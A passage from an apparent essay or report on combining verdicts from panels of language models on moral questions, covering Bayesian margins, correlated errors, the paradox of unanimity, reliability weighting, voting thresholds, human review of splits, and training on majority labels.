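After a vote on the nurse case, a user can see that six models answered "unacceptable" and three "acceptable", but not which answer is correct. The jury theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right, but the user needs to know how likely this majority is to be right given the six-to-three split.

### What the margin tells an observer

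Suppose that the voters are independent, that each has competence *p* whichever answer is correct, and that the two answers were equally likely to be correct before the vote. A particular pattern of *h* votes against *k* has probability $p^h q^k$ if the majority is right and $q^h p^k$ if it is wrong, where *q* = 1 − *p*. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the probability that the majority is right:

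$$\frac{p^h q^k}{p^h q^k + q^h p^k} = \frac{1}{1+(q/p)^d}$$

Here *d* = *h* − *k* is the margin. With a competence of 0.7, a majority of six to three is right 93% of the time, the same as a majority of three to none. Nine unanimous voters are right 99.95% of the time.

Condorcet knew this formula, and *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) shows how counterintuitive it is. A vote of 507 to 493 is better evidence than a vote of 12 to 0, because its margin is 14 instead of 12. A developer who accepts any two-thirds majority is therefore using the wrong rule. At a competence of 0.7, a 2-to-1 vote is right 70% of the time, while a 20-to-10 vote is right 99.98% of the time.

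List also shows that the formula leaves out, among other things, how likely each answer was before the vote. If only one in 1,000 of the acts a developer screens is unacceptable, nine unanimous votes for "unacceptable" are right only about 67% of the time.

The formula also assumes that voters are equally good at recognising both answers. Suppose each model condemns 90% of unacceptable acts but approves only 60% of acceptable ones, so that both figures are above one half. A vote of three to none for "unacceptable" is then right 92% of the time, but a vote of six to three is right only 38% of the time. A majority can therefore be evidence for the other side, because these models condemn so readily that three votes for "acceptable" outweigh six against. The biases towards "no" and towards inaction that earlier sections described could create this imbalance.

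### Nine voters who share errors

To repeat the calculation for correlated voters, we need a model of how they share errors. Zhang uses the beta-binomial model, in which competence varies from question to question. For each question, nature draws a competence from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and the voters then answer independently with that competence. The two parameters of the curve follow from the average competence *p* and the error correlation *r*:

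$$a = \frac{p(1-r)}{r}, \qquad b = \frac{(1-p)(1-r)}{r}$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *r* = 0.4, *a* is 1.05 and *b* is 0.45. All nine voters are right on 32.6% of questions and all nine are wrong on 4.2%, so a unanimous verdict is right only about 88% of the time. That is only slightly better than the 84% for two independent voters who agree. Reaching 95% confidence takes four unanimous votes if the voters are independent, but about forty with this correlation.

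Kohli's nine models, whose average competence and correlation were close to these values, gave a similar result. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 language questions and right on 290 of those (90.9%). Their error rate on unanimous questions was therefore 9.1%, compared with about 0.02% in a simulation of independent voters. Having three answer options helped a little, because on another 22 questions all nine models were wrong but split between the two wrong answers, and their disagreement was a sign of a problem.

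For moral questions, we can use the agreement rates that Machidon and colleagues report to calculate how often unanimous verdicts matched the human majority. Their three models split on about 13% of items. When the models were unanimous, their verdict matched the human majority between 92% and 97% of the time, depending on how often the lone dissenter matched it on the split items. Unanimous verdicts from three independent models of the same accuracy would have matched it 99.8% of the time.

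Agreement is the weakest evidence when a panel nearly always agrees. Zhang found that when Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all made a call on the same stock, they unanimously advised buying more than 95% of the time. That advice was right only seven to nine percentage points more often than stocks rose anyway.

### The paradox of unanimity

In the beta-binomial model, nine votes to none is still the best evidence a panel can give, but unanimity isn't always the strongest evidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical laboratory test that tells whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy and is wrong 30% of the time. One pot in 100 comes from a workshop whose methods spoil the test, so that it indicates Britain 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. As results for Britain accumulate, confidence that the pot is British rises to about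 95% after five tests, then falls to 62% after 20 unanimous results, because such a long run is much more likely when the test is spoiled than when it works normally.

The same arithmetic applies to nine models if the wording of one question in 100 makes each of them answer "unacceptable" 90% of the time, whatever the correct answer is. On all other questions they are independent and have a competence of 0.7. The last column of this table shows how likely a majority for "unacceptable" is to be right:

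| Vote | Independent voters | Correlated voters (*r* = 0.4) | Independent voters with a rare shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 0 | 99.95% | 88% | 92% |
| 8 to 1 | 99.7% | 75% | 97% |
| 7 to 2 | 98.6% | 67% | 98% |
| 6 to 3 | 93% | 60% | 93% |
| 5 to 4 | 70% | 53% | 70% |

If misleading wording occasionally affects all nine models, a seven-to-two vote is the strongest evidence that the majority is right, and even six to three is slightly stronger evidence than a unanimous vote. All nine models give the correct answer only 4% of the time when the wording doesn't mislead them, but they all say "unacceptable" 39% of the time when it does. So about one in six unanimous votes for "unacceptable" comes from a misleading question, even though such questions are rare.

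Gunn and colleagues find an ancient precedent in the Talmud, which says that the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if every judge voted to convict. They also calculate that if 1% of police line-ups are biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% confidence.

Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, makes a similar argument about scientists, where the hidden failure is groupthink. In one example, a layperson knows that most of 100 experts accept a theory, but thinks there is a 1% chance that the rest copied the majority. The theory then gets the most support when 95 of the experts accept it, and agreement by all 100 is about as convincing as agreement by 86. Dellsén excludes claims that experts could hardly get wrong, such as the Earth being round, because we would expect everyone to agree on those.

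Whether unanimity is suspicious therefore depends on how often the voters would agree if nothing were wrong. The correlated voters' unanimous verdicts remain the most reliable in the table because many of the questions they vote on are easy. It is no cause for concern if nine models all agree that a driver should not accelerate towards a pedestrian, but it might be if they all agree on a dilemma that divides people.

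Kohli's panel behaved more like the correlated voters. Its majority was right on 63.1% of the questions where the models disagreed, compared with 90.9% of the unanimous ones. The 63.1% figure combines narrow and wide splits, so eight-to-one votes may have been as reliable as unanimous ones. But the gap does show that unanimity isn't generally a bad sign.

### Agreement as a confidence score

Many systems use agreement among one model's own samples as a measure of confidence. Ding used the samples from the graduate course to test how well this works. Across 12 combinations of model, prompt and test, the rank correlation between the level of agreement and whether the majority was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. (A correlation of 0 would mean that questions with a correct majority ranked no higher for agreement, on average, than questions with a wrong one.)

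The correlation was lowest for GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions, where it agreed with itself most. Its majority answer was right 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. When at least 80% of samples agreed, GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time and mini 36%. These are old models, but Ding saw a similar pattern in a small test of newer Claude models. Opus 4.7 agreed with itself more than Sonnet 4.6 did but was slightly less accurate.

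Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the order of the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of them.

Checking with a second company's model helped less than one might hope. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 of 46 questions, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. Given how often each model picked each option, we would expect about five such matches by chance. The sample is small, and a few of the labels may be wrong.

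Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus took 60% fewer samples and didn't increase errors. This works because extra samples rarely change a lopsided vote, whether or not it is right.

### Good panels often look divided

If complete agreement proves less than it seems to, disagreement is also less alarming than it looks. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often a panel of *K* independent advisers visibly splits, with at least two votes on each side:

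$$1 - q^{K-1}(Kp+q) - p^{K-1}(Kq+p)$$

Twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time have a correct majority more than 99.999% of the time, yet they visibly split on 61% of questions. With nine advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time and the panel visibly splits 80% of the time. Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a visible split more likely. If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a visible split. Below 80%, a split becomes more likely once the panel is large enough, which happens at 14 advisers if each is right 70% of the time and at six if each is right 60% of the time.

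A narrow vote should still lower a user's confidence. If fourteen independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time, but when they split eight to six, the probability that the majority is right drops to 84%.

Too little disagreement can be a sign that models make the same mistakes. In simulations of 14 advisers, Sasahara and colleagues found that a latent correlation of 0.5 reduced the share of questions on which the advisers split from 95% to 63%. It also raised the chance that all 14 were wrong from one in 20 million to about one in 66. A developer could compare a panel's split rate with the rate expected from independent voters, but would have to allow for easy questions, which also produce agreement. The split rate also can't show which side is right, because advisers who are right 30% of the time split exactly as often as advisers who are right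 70% of the time.

### Convergence as evidence for a moral claim

Sasahara and colleagues limit their analysis to questions with a known kind of right answer, such as whether two drugs interact, and warn that treating a contested issue as settled can hide legitimate disagreement. But moral realists expect good judges to converge on moral truths. If they are right, convergence among models on a moral answer should be some evidence for it.

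How strongly agreement among models supports a moral claim depends on how likely they would be to agree on it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Suppose nine models would all endorse a true claim 90% of the time. If they would all endorse a false one only 5% of the time, their agreement should raise a reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 95%. If their shared training would make them all endorse a false one 60% of the time, their agreement should raise that confidence only to 60%. On exam questions, researchers can estimate how often models agree on false claims by counting unanimous errors. To do the same on moral questions, they would already have to know which claims are false. Without that knowledge, they can't tell from agreement alone whether the models share an insight or a bias.

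*Could we find evidence for moral realism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI systems built by different methods all concluded that eating animals is wrong, their agreement would be some evidence for that conclusion and for moral realism. The essay acknowledges that the agreement could also come from shared human data, or from the fact that habits such as cooperation are useful for almost any goal, but it argues that agreement would still be somewhat more likely if there were moral facts.

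That reply is reasonable, but "somewhat" could mean "hardly at all". One commenter objected that someone who can design minds can make them accept any ethical framework. Developers do choose what behaviour to reward, so today's models may agree partly because their developers made similar choices.

A common version of the argument relies on models from different countries. *Preliminary evidence for value convergence in AI models*, a small test published on the forum LessWrong, gave each model 20 trials. It reported convergence in 60% and 80% of trials for two models from the American company Meta, and in 75% for one from the Chinese company Alibaba. We can't tell how much such figures prove without knowing how often these models would converge on a false claim.

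A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to whether its errors are independent of other models' errors. In Kohli's panel, the errors of France's Mistral Large 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 had a correlation of 0.56, the third highest of 36 pairs. Multilingual models do not necessarily reflect a wider range of moral outlooks either. Mohammadi and colleagues tested small, old models and found that they gave a rather liberal picture of the world's moral views. The multilingual models were not clearly better than the rest at capturing differences between countries.

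Farid and colleagues found that the models they studied reasoned in similar ways in different languages. When they traced responses back to training text, they found little word-for-word overlap, and the sources differed from language to language. This is some evidence against the simplest explanation for the similarity, that models repeat the same documents in every language. The researchers conclude that similar moral ideas can emerge from different texts. But a search for identical wording would miss ideas that spread by translation or paraphrase, and different texts can contain the same prejudice.

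Agreement between two models would be better evidence if they learned from texts with little in common, did not train on each other's outputs, and had developers who collected ratings from different groups of people. The evidence would be stronger still if the models agreed on something their training discouraged. For example, if both sets of texts and both groups of raters mostly defended a practice, and both models condemned it anyway after reasoning about it, shared bias would be a poor explanation. As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, no current pair of leading models comes close to meeting these conditions.

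Disagreement on other questions might also make agreement among models stronger evidence. Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that when experts disagree about some matters, outsiders have more reason to trust them where they agree. Models do disagree on many contested dilemmas, but these disagreements would have to be stable to suggest independent thought, because a model that often contradicts its own earlier verdicts will disagree with others for that reason alone.

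Agreement among models is most useful when they agree on reasons that people can check. Another commenter on the forum essay argued that if AI systems reasoned brilliantly about ethics, the evidence would be in their arguments, not in their agreement. If a model's answer relies on the claim that the nurse's friend had asked her to look at the file, anyone can check that claim against the case description. If it relies on a principle, people can test the principle on other cases.

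Agreement on reasons isn't enough without such checks. Machidon and colleagues had models and human annotators classify excuses by whether they were irrelevant to a duty, made it impossible to fulfil, or were themselves morally right or wrong. Two leading models chose the same classification 77% of the time, compared with 63% for two human annotators and 54% for a model and an annotator. The models may just share a habit of explanation. The researchers also warn that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. That matters less if the argument is good, since an argument can be sound whatever caused the model to write it. But then one model with a sound argument is enough, and agreement from other models adds little.

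### Using disagreement to call in people

A developer can use a vote without trusting the majority, by sending questions on which the models disagree to a person. In Kohli's test, the panel's majority was wrong on 280 questions, and the models had disagreed on about 250 of them. Reviewing every split would therefore have given people a chance to correct about 90% of the errors, but they would have had to review 681 of the 1,000 questions.

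The other 29 errors would have gone through with unanimous support. On Machidon and colleagues' moral questions, a developer who reviewed only the items on which the models disagreed would have looked at about 13% of them. The developer would have missed the items, between 2.6% and 7% of the total, on which the three models agreed with each other but not with the human majority. One of these was the case of the truck seller who expects a customer to recommend him.

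Disagreement among models also isn't a reliable sign that people disagree. In Kohli's data, the rank correlation between model disagreement and human disagreement was only 0.30. A developer who wants people to decide contested moral questions should therefore select some of those questions by topic, whether or not the models disagree on them.

To find unanimous errors, the developer has to check some unanimous verdicts as well. If 9% of them were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain about nine errors. Reviewers would notice these errors only if they didn't share the bias that caused them, so choosing reviewers matters as much as choosing models.

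## Can better aggregation or a more varied panel fix the problem?

Human reviewers can correct only the verdicts they look at, so researchers have also tried to improve the vote itself. The oldest method gives better voters more weight.

### Weighting votes by reliability

If a voter is right with probability *p*, each of their votes multiplies the odds in favour of a verdict by *p*/(1 − *p*). Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying odds, so the natural weight for that voter is

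$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under the log-odds rule, which Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in 1982, the group adopts the verdict with the larger total weight. No rule is more accurate if the voters are independent and both answers are equally likely to be correct before the vote.

A voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time has 0.41, and one who guesses at random has 0. In the earlier example, with one 90% voter and two 60% voters, a simple majority was right only 79% of the time. With log-odds weights, the group always follows the 90% voter and is right 90% of the time. Six 60% voters would all have to agree to outweigh the 90% voter. A voter who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote for "acceptable" counts as evidence for "unacceptable".

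### Estimating reliability from agreement

The log-odds rule needs each voter's reliability, which normally requires an answer key. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene described a way to do without one in 1979. A simple version for a panel of models goes like this:

1. Treat all the models as equally reliable, and take the majority verdict on each question as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each model's reliability from how often it matches the provisional answers.
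3. Turn these estimates into log-odds weights and work out a new provisional answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full method uses probabilities instead of definite answers. If the current weights make "unacceptable" 80% likely, a model that gave this verdict gets 0.8 of a match.

This works well when errors are independent, because reliable models then agree with each other more often than unreliable ones do. But models can also agree because they share a bias, and the method can't separate that agreement from agreement due to reliability.

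Suppose nine hypothetical models answer a set of two-option questions. On 70% of the questions, each model is independently right 90% of the time. The other 30% test whether a model wrongly prefers inaction. Six models always get these wrong, while the other three are still right 90% of the time. The six biased models are therefore right on 63% of all questions, and the three unbiased ones on 90%.

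The biased models always outvote the others on the questions about inaction, so the provisional answers to those questions are all wrong. In step 2, the biased models match the provisional answers about 93% of the time and the unbiased ones only about 66%. The method therefore gives each of the six worst models nearly four times as much weight as each of the three best, and further rounds don't correct this. The weighted vote is right about 70% of the time, the same as a simple majority. With weights based on the models' true accuracy, it would be right about 91% of the time.

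*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) proves that patterns of agreement can reveal how reliable each model is, provided that errors are independent, at least three models do better or worse than chance, and questions have at least three answer options. With only two options, independent models that are each right 70% of the time agree in exactly the same patterns as independent models that are each right 30% of the time, so the method works only if the majority is assumed to be usually right.

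### Why weights helped one panel and not another

Rozza and colleagues tested a simplified version of Dawid and Skene's method on nine small open-weight models and 1,560 questions about science, law, arithmetic and common sense. They also compared having each model cast a single vote with having it answer eight times and split its vote among its answers. For example, a model that answered A five times and B three times would give five eighths of its vote to A.

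| How the answers were combined | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One vote each, equal weights | 63.0% |
| One vote each, weights from agreement | 72.3% |
| Divided votes, equal weights | 71.4% |
| Divided votes, weights from an answer key | 76.2% |
| Divided votes, weights from agreement | 76.9% |
| Best single model | 75.0% |

Weights based on agreement among the models did at least as well as weights based on an answer key, even though the agreement method uses no correct answers. The panel also beat its best member, but about four fifths of its lead came from 120 arithmetic problems, where the best model overall was mediocre and another model was much stronger.

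Kohli tried the same kind of method on nine leading models, and it barely helped:

| Dataset | Simple majority | Weights from agreement | Weights from an answer key | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 70.7% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 89.5% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the simple majority's accuracy and the accuracy expected from independent voters. A third method, which also accounted for correlations between models, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

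The two panels differed most in how much their members' accuracy varied. The accuracy of Rozza and colleagues' models ranged from 24% to 75%, so a simple majority gave a lot of influence to models that were little better than guessing. Kohli's models all scored between 64% and 72% on MNLI. With log-odds weights based on those scores, almost any five models would still outweigh the other four, so weighting could rarely change the verdict. Weighting can help when a panel has some very weak members, but it does little when the models have similar accuracy and make the same mistakes.

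Even in the successful study, the method could fail badly when each of the nine models cast a single vote. The estimates that best fitted the pattern of agreement gave negative weights to the strongest models and were right only about 9% of the time. The researchers avoided this result because their starting point led to a different, worse-fitting solution. They suggest checking how often the weighted verdict matches the most common answer, since the failed versions rarely matched it. This check makes sense for exam questions, but it would also reject correct weights if most of the panel shared a moral error.

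### Methods that allow for shared errors

Newer methods try to model the errors that judges share. *CARE* (2026) assumes that true quality is only one of several hidden factors that influence the judges' scores. It proves that ignoring the other factors distorts the result, and that the distortion grows as those factors become stronger relative to quality. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) estimates the dependence between judges directly. It argues that judges don't fall into neat groups, because their training data, designs and prompts overlap in many ways.

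Such methods can reduce the influence of a few models that copy each other's errors, but they can't do much about errors that every model shares. Rozza and colleagues extended their method to include a wrong answer that attracts several models at once, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. *AGORA* (2026), which weights judges by their estimated reliability, acknowledges that a combined score learned only from the judges inherits any bias they all have.

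On moral questions, a method might find two hidden factors behind the models' verdicts, such as concern for the victim and reluctance to interfere. The votes alone don't show which one is the bias. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* recommends using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy, find shared mistakes and choose a voting method before applying it to new cases. This is good advice, but someone has to decide the correct verdicts for those examples, and any prejudice in those decisions will carry over into the voting weights.

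### A collective moral score

*Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* adapts Dawid and Skene's method to moral judgments. The models scored each of 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable) under five headings: justice, virtue, duty, utility and common sense. The method assumes that each dilemma is really either acceptable or unacceptable under each heading. It describes each model by two bell curves, cut off at 0 and 1, one for the scores the model tends to give acceptable cases and one for the scores it tends to give unacceptable cases.

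The method starts by assuming every model's scores centre on 0.8 for acceptable cases and 0.2 for unacceptable ones. It uses these assumed distributions and the models' actual scores to calculate the probability that each case is acceptable. It then uses these probabilities to re-estimate each model's distributions, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

Fitting curves to each model's scores separately corrects for models that are generally harsh or lenient. The curves for GPT-3.5 centred on 0.55 for acceptable cases and 0.27 for unacceptable ones, while those for GPT-4o mini centred on 0.66 and 0.42. A score of 0.45 from GPT-3.5 is therefore evidence that a case is acceptable, with odds of about 1.5 to 1, but the same score from GPT-4o mini is evidence that it is unacceptable, with odds of more than 3 to 1.

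The researchers describe their aim as "coherence over correctness". To test the method, they added a fake model that answered 0 or 1 at random. Under simple averaging, the fake model matched the collective opinion better than any real model, because its extreme scores swung the average while the real models' scores mostly stayed near the middle. Under the new method, it had almost no effect. This shows that the method can filter out random noise, which is easy to detect because it doesn't match the other models' answers, but a model with the same bias as the others would look reliable.

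In another test, the researchers adjusted how one older Llama model represented the words "deontology" (the ethics of duty) and "utilitarianism" to bring its scores closer to the consensus. Its agreement with the consensus on deontology rose from 38 to 59 on F1, a scale that runs from 0 to 100. The researchers take such improvements as a sign that the consensus contains coherent moral knowledge, though a model can learn a coherent prejudice just as easily. The adjustment failed when the whole panel consisted of Llama models that disagreed widely, which at least suggests that the test can detect a consensus too weak to learn from.

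A small comparison with people was less encouraging. On 400 dilemmas, the collective verdict matched human verdicts 56% of the time for duty and 61% for utility, where chance would give 50%. On the cases people found clearest, the figures rose to 68% and 78%. In one case, the narrator gave some nephews a games console, then traded it for furniture because they were neglecting school. Groups of Asian and European annotators both found this acceptable, but the models collectively judged it wrong. The researchers suggest that such verdicts can offer a valuable alternative perspective. They may, but if the verdicts are judged only by their coherence, disagreeing with people can never count as an error.

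### Requiring more or fewer votes

A simple majority treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. If wrongly approving an act is worse than wrongly condemning it, a developer can require more votes for approval. Li and Hai measure the loss from such a rule as

$$\Pr(\text{reject}\mid\text{acceptable}) + \kappa\,\Pr(\text{approve}\mid\text{unacceptable})$$

Here κ combines how common unacceptable acts are with how much worse it is to approve one. If half the acts are unacceptable and wrong approval is ten times as bad as wrong rejection, κ is 10. For nine independent models that are each right 80% of the time, the results are:

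| Votes needed to approve | Acceptable acts rejected | Unacceptable acts approved | Loss, κ = 1 | Loss, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 8.6% | 0.3% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 26.2% | 0.03% | 0.26 | 0.26 |

A simple majority is best when the two mistakes are equally bad, but requiring six votes nearly halves the loss when κ is 10.

Shared errors make strict voting rules, such as requiring unanimity, less protective. Nine independent models would almost never all approve an unacceptable act, but nine models that share errors as in the earlier one-factor example would do so about one time in 50.

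Li and Hai used half of their test items to choose a threshold for each committee of models and the other half to measure its loss, with κ ranging from 0.25 to 4. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.25 (losses are multiplied by 100). Choosing the threshold by cost, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss by about 13%, to 52.50. Also allowing for correlated errors reduced it to 50.77, about 16% below the simple majority. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking costs into account, although allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases.

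A threshold can also correct a shared bias if the developer knows its direction and size. In the earlier example of models that condemn 90% of unacceptable acts but approve only 60% of acceptable ones, a verdict of "unacceptable" is more likely wrong than right when six of nine models vote for it, but right 89% of the time when seven do. Requiring seven votes to condemn an act would therefore offset the models' harshness. But measuring the bias requires an answer key, and setting κ requires a moral judgment about which mistakes are worse. If a prejudice makes models too harsh on one group and too lenient on another, the developer would need a separate threshold for each group.

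### Different models and assigned outlooks

More varied voters would address the cause of the problem, which is correlated errors. Kohli estimates that halving the error correlation, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise the effective number of votes from 2.2 to 3.5 and close about half of the gap in accuracy. But choosing models from different families doesn't reduce the correlation. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the seven counted as 1.93 votes, which implies their average correlation rose to about 0.44. The best models tended to fail on the same difficult questions. Rozza and colleagues also found that small models with different origins gave the same wrong answers about as often as models from the same line.

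An easier option is to assign each model, or each copy of one model, a different ethical outlook, such as utilitarianism or a strict code of duties. Whether this changes the models' errors or only their wording is largely untested. Kohli found that rewording the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged, but didn't test assigned roles and notes that they could have a larger effect.

Assigning roles to models can change their verdicts. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, cite a 2024 experiment in which models playing supporters of political parties showed partisan biases similar to people's. The scores for the 42,501 Reddit dilemmas also depended on the moral theory. Combined scores for duty and utility had a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.83 for justice and virtue. These figures don't measure how correlated the errors were, because many acts are wrong under every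 theory and even perfect judges would give correlated scores. Each model also scored all five headings in response to the same prompt, which may have made its scores more alike.

Assigned outlooks also change what the vote measures. When a model judges the footbridge dilemma as a utilitarian, "push the man" may be an accurate report of what utilitarianism implies, even if pushing him is wrong. A panel with three utilitarian roles and two duty-based ones will tend to recommend pushing him, and reversing the numbers will tend to reverse the recommendation, so the developer who chooses the roles largely chooses the verdict. Roles may be more useful for collecting considerations that a single prompt would miss, which people can then weigh.

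Researchers could test whether roles make errors more independent by giving every role the same questions and comparing the results with those of the same model without a role. They would have to check accuracy as well as correlation, because a role that made the model answer at random would also reduce the correlation. They would also need to check for mistakes unrelated to ethical theory, which the model may repeat in every role, such as overlooking the sentence that says the nurse's friend asked her to check the file.

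### Adding people to the panel

Adding people can also make a panel more varied. Abels and Lenaerts compared 18 models with people who had judged whether news headlines were genuine. Half of the headlines were real. In the rest, the researchers had swapped groups, for example by changing "men" to "women" and vice versa in a report that men were more likely than women to feel better off. The task is factual, but the researchers designed it to reveal prejudice about age, ethnicity and gender.

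The study measured similarity with the Q-statistic, which is 0 for independent voters and 1 if one voter is never right on a question the other gets wrong. The average was 0.86 for pairs of models and 0.39 for pairs of people. These figures aren't comparable with error correlations, which are usually lower. For example, two voters who are each right on 60 of 100 questions, and both right on 48, have a Q of 0.81 but an error correlation of 0.5.

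On average, people were right 55% of the time and models 61%. The researchers then formed groups of eight and combined their ratings in two ways. They took a simple average, or they used headlines with known answers to learn separate weights for each topic:

| Group of eight | Simple average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Models chosen at random | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| Models with the best general test scores | 65.4% | 75.2% |
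| Those models and people | 67.8% | 81.3% |

Replacing some of the strong models with people added 2.4 percentage points under simple averaging and 6.1 with learned weights, which could favour people who were good at a particular topic. Learned weights added nearly ten points even without any people.

In the same study, simple averaging reduced the noise around a shared bias but not the bias itself. On altered headlines about gender, the models rated good news about women as more believable than good news about men, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. In most individual models, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the average of eight models, it was still 0.11 but statistically significant.

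Learned weights reduced some biases. With genuine headlines about ethnicity, simple averages of models favoured White people over African Americans by 0.24. Learned weights reduced this to 0.11 in groups of strong models and to 0.04 in groups that also included people.

These results are encouraging, but moral questions lack the known answers that the researchers used to learn the weights. People may also add less variety on moral questions, because models learned many of their moral views from people. If the people on a mixed panel share a prejudice that the models learned from the same society, they will tend to confirm the models' error. For a majoritarian, however, people drawn at random from the community are good voters by definition, and it is the inclusion of models that needs justification.

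### Voting on reasons instead of verdicts

A developer can also change the question that the models vote on. Suppose that reading the file is acceptable only if the nurse's friend would have agreed and the hospital's rules allow it. Three models answer as follows:

| | Would the friend have agreed? | Do the rules allow it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Yes | Yes | Acceptable |
| Model 2 | Yes | No | Unacceptable |
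| Model 3 | No | Yes | Unacceptable |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Unacceptable |

Each model's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts both conditions and rejects the verdict that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, and the university tenure committee described earlier had the same problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgments can meet a few natural requirements and always avoid such contradictions. The developer can stay consistent by counting only the verdicts, or by counting only the answers about the conditions and deriving the verdict from them.

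The choice can affect accuracy a great deal. Suppose nine independent models are each right 70% of the time about each condition, and each model's errors on the two conditions are also independent:

| What is true | One model's verdict is right | Majority on the verdict is right | Verdict from majorities on the conditions is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% | 48% | 81% |
| Only one holds | 79% | 98% | 91% |
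| Neither holds | 91% | 99.9% | 99% |

When both conditions hold, a model has to be right about both to call the act acceptable, so its chance of reaching the correct verdict falls just below one half. A majority vote on the verdict is then slightly less accurate than a single model, while a separate vote on each condition is much more accurate. When only one condition holds, voting on the verdict is more accurate than voting on the conditions, because a model can be wrong about a condition and still reach the correct verdict. A developer who mainly wants to avoid wrongly approving an act might therefore prefer to have the models vote on the verdict.

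Voting on conditions requires the developer to decide which conditions matter and how they combine, and this can be the most controversial part of a moral question. It also doesn't make errors independent, since one misleading sentence could wrongly convince all nine models that the friend would have objected. But a person can check a claim about the friend's wishes against the description of the case much more easily than they can check a bare verdict of "unacceptable".

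## What happens when majority verdicts are used as training data?

A developer who takes a majority of nine answers has to generate nine answers for every new question. If the developer instead trains a model on majority verdicts, the nine answers are needed only for the questions in the training data. If the training works, the model needs one answer to reach a verdict that used to take nine, and it can also judge cases that nobody voted on.

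### What the trained model keeps and loses

Suppose each training label is the majority of nine verdicts from the invented model A, which is right 80% of the time on 70% of questions and 30% of the time on the rest. Voting raises its accuracy from 65% to 71.6%, and a model that learned the labels perfectly would match that accuracy with one answer per question. It would avoid the occasional mistakes that voting removes. But most labels on the harder questions are wrong, and the trained model would reliably repeat those wrong verdicts.

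Before training, two answers from model A to the same question disagreed 32% of the time on the easier questions and 42% on the harder ones. A developer could use these disagreements to choose cases for a person to review. After training, the model gives nearly the same verdict every time on both kinds of question, so the developer can no longer choose cases this way.

The labels also leave out the reasons behind minority verdicts. If only one of nine responses about the nurse mentions that her friend had asked her to check the file, a majority vote discards that response in that case. Training on the vote also makes similar responses less likely in later cases, including those where such a detail determines the right verdict.

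### Can a model do better than its teachers?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, studied when a model that learns by imitation can outperform everyone it imitates. They use the word "transcendence" for a model whose average score is higher than the best expert's. In their theory, *k* experts label the data, and each expert is equally likely to label any given question. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of the experts' answer probabilities:

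$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x)$$

Here $f_i(y \mid x)$ is the probability that expert *i* gives answer *y* to question *x*. If the model answers at random according to the average of these probabilities, its score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best of them. It can beat the best expert only at a low temperature, where it gives the answer with the highest average probability, which is also the answer that would win a vote among a very large number of the experts' answers.

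A model can outperform the expert it learns from, even when a single expert supplies all the training data. Zhang and colleagues consider an expert who picks an answer at random with probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly. They prove that a model trained on this expert's answers outperforms the expert at a low enough temperature. With two options and ρ = 0.6, the expert is right 70% of the time. The correct answer is therefore the more common one for every question, and a model that always gives the more common answer is right 100% of the time.

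The proof relies on the expert's mistakes being random. A different expert might always get the same 30% of questions wrong because of a prejudice, and always get the rest right. This expert's answers contain no noise to remove, so a model that imitates them will be right 70% of the time at any temperature.

Several experts can make up for each other's ignorance if they guess where they don't know. Suppose nine experts each know the answers in one field and toss a coin in the other eight. Each is right about 56% of the time. On any question, the correct answer also has an average probability of about 56%, because one expert knows it and the other eight each have a 50% chance of guessing it. A model trained on all nine would always be right at temperature 0, where it gives the most likely answer. But if the eight who don't know share a misconception and each choose the wrong answer more than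 56.25% of the time, the wrong answer becomes the most likely one and the model learns it.

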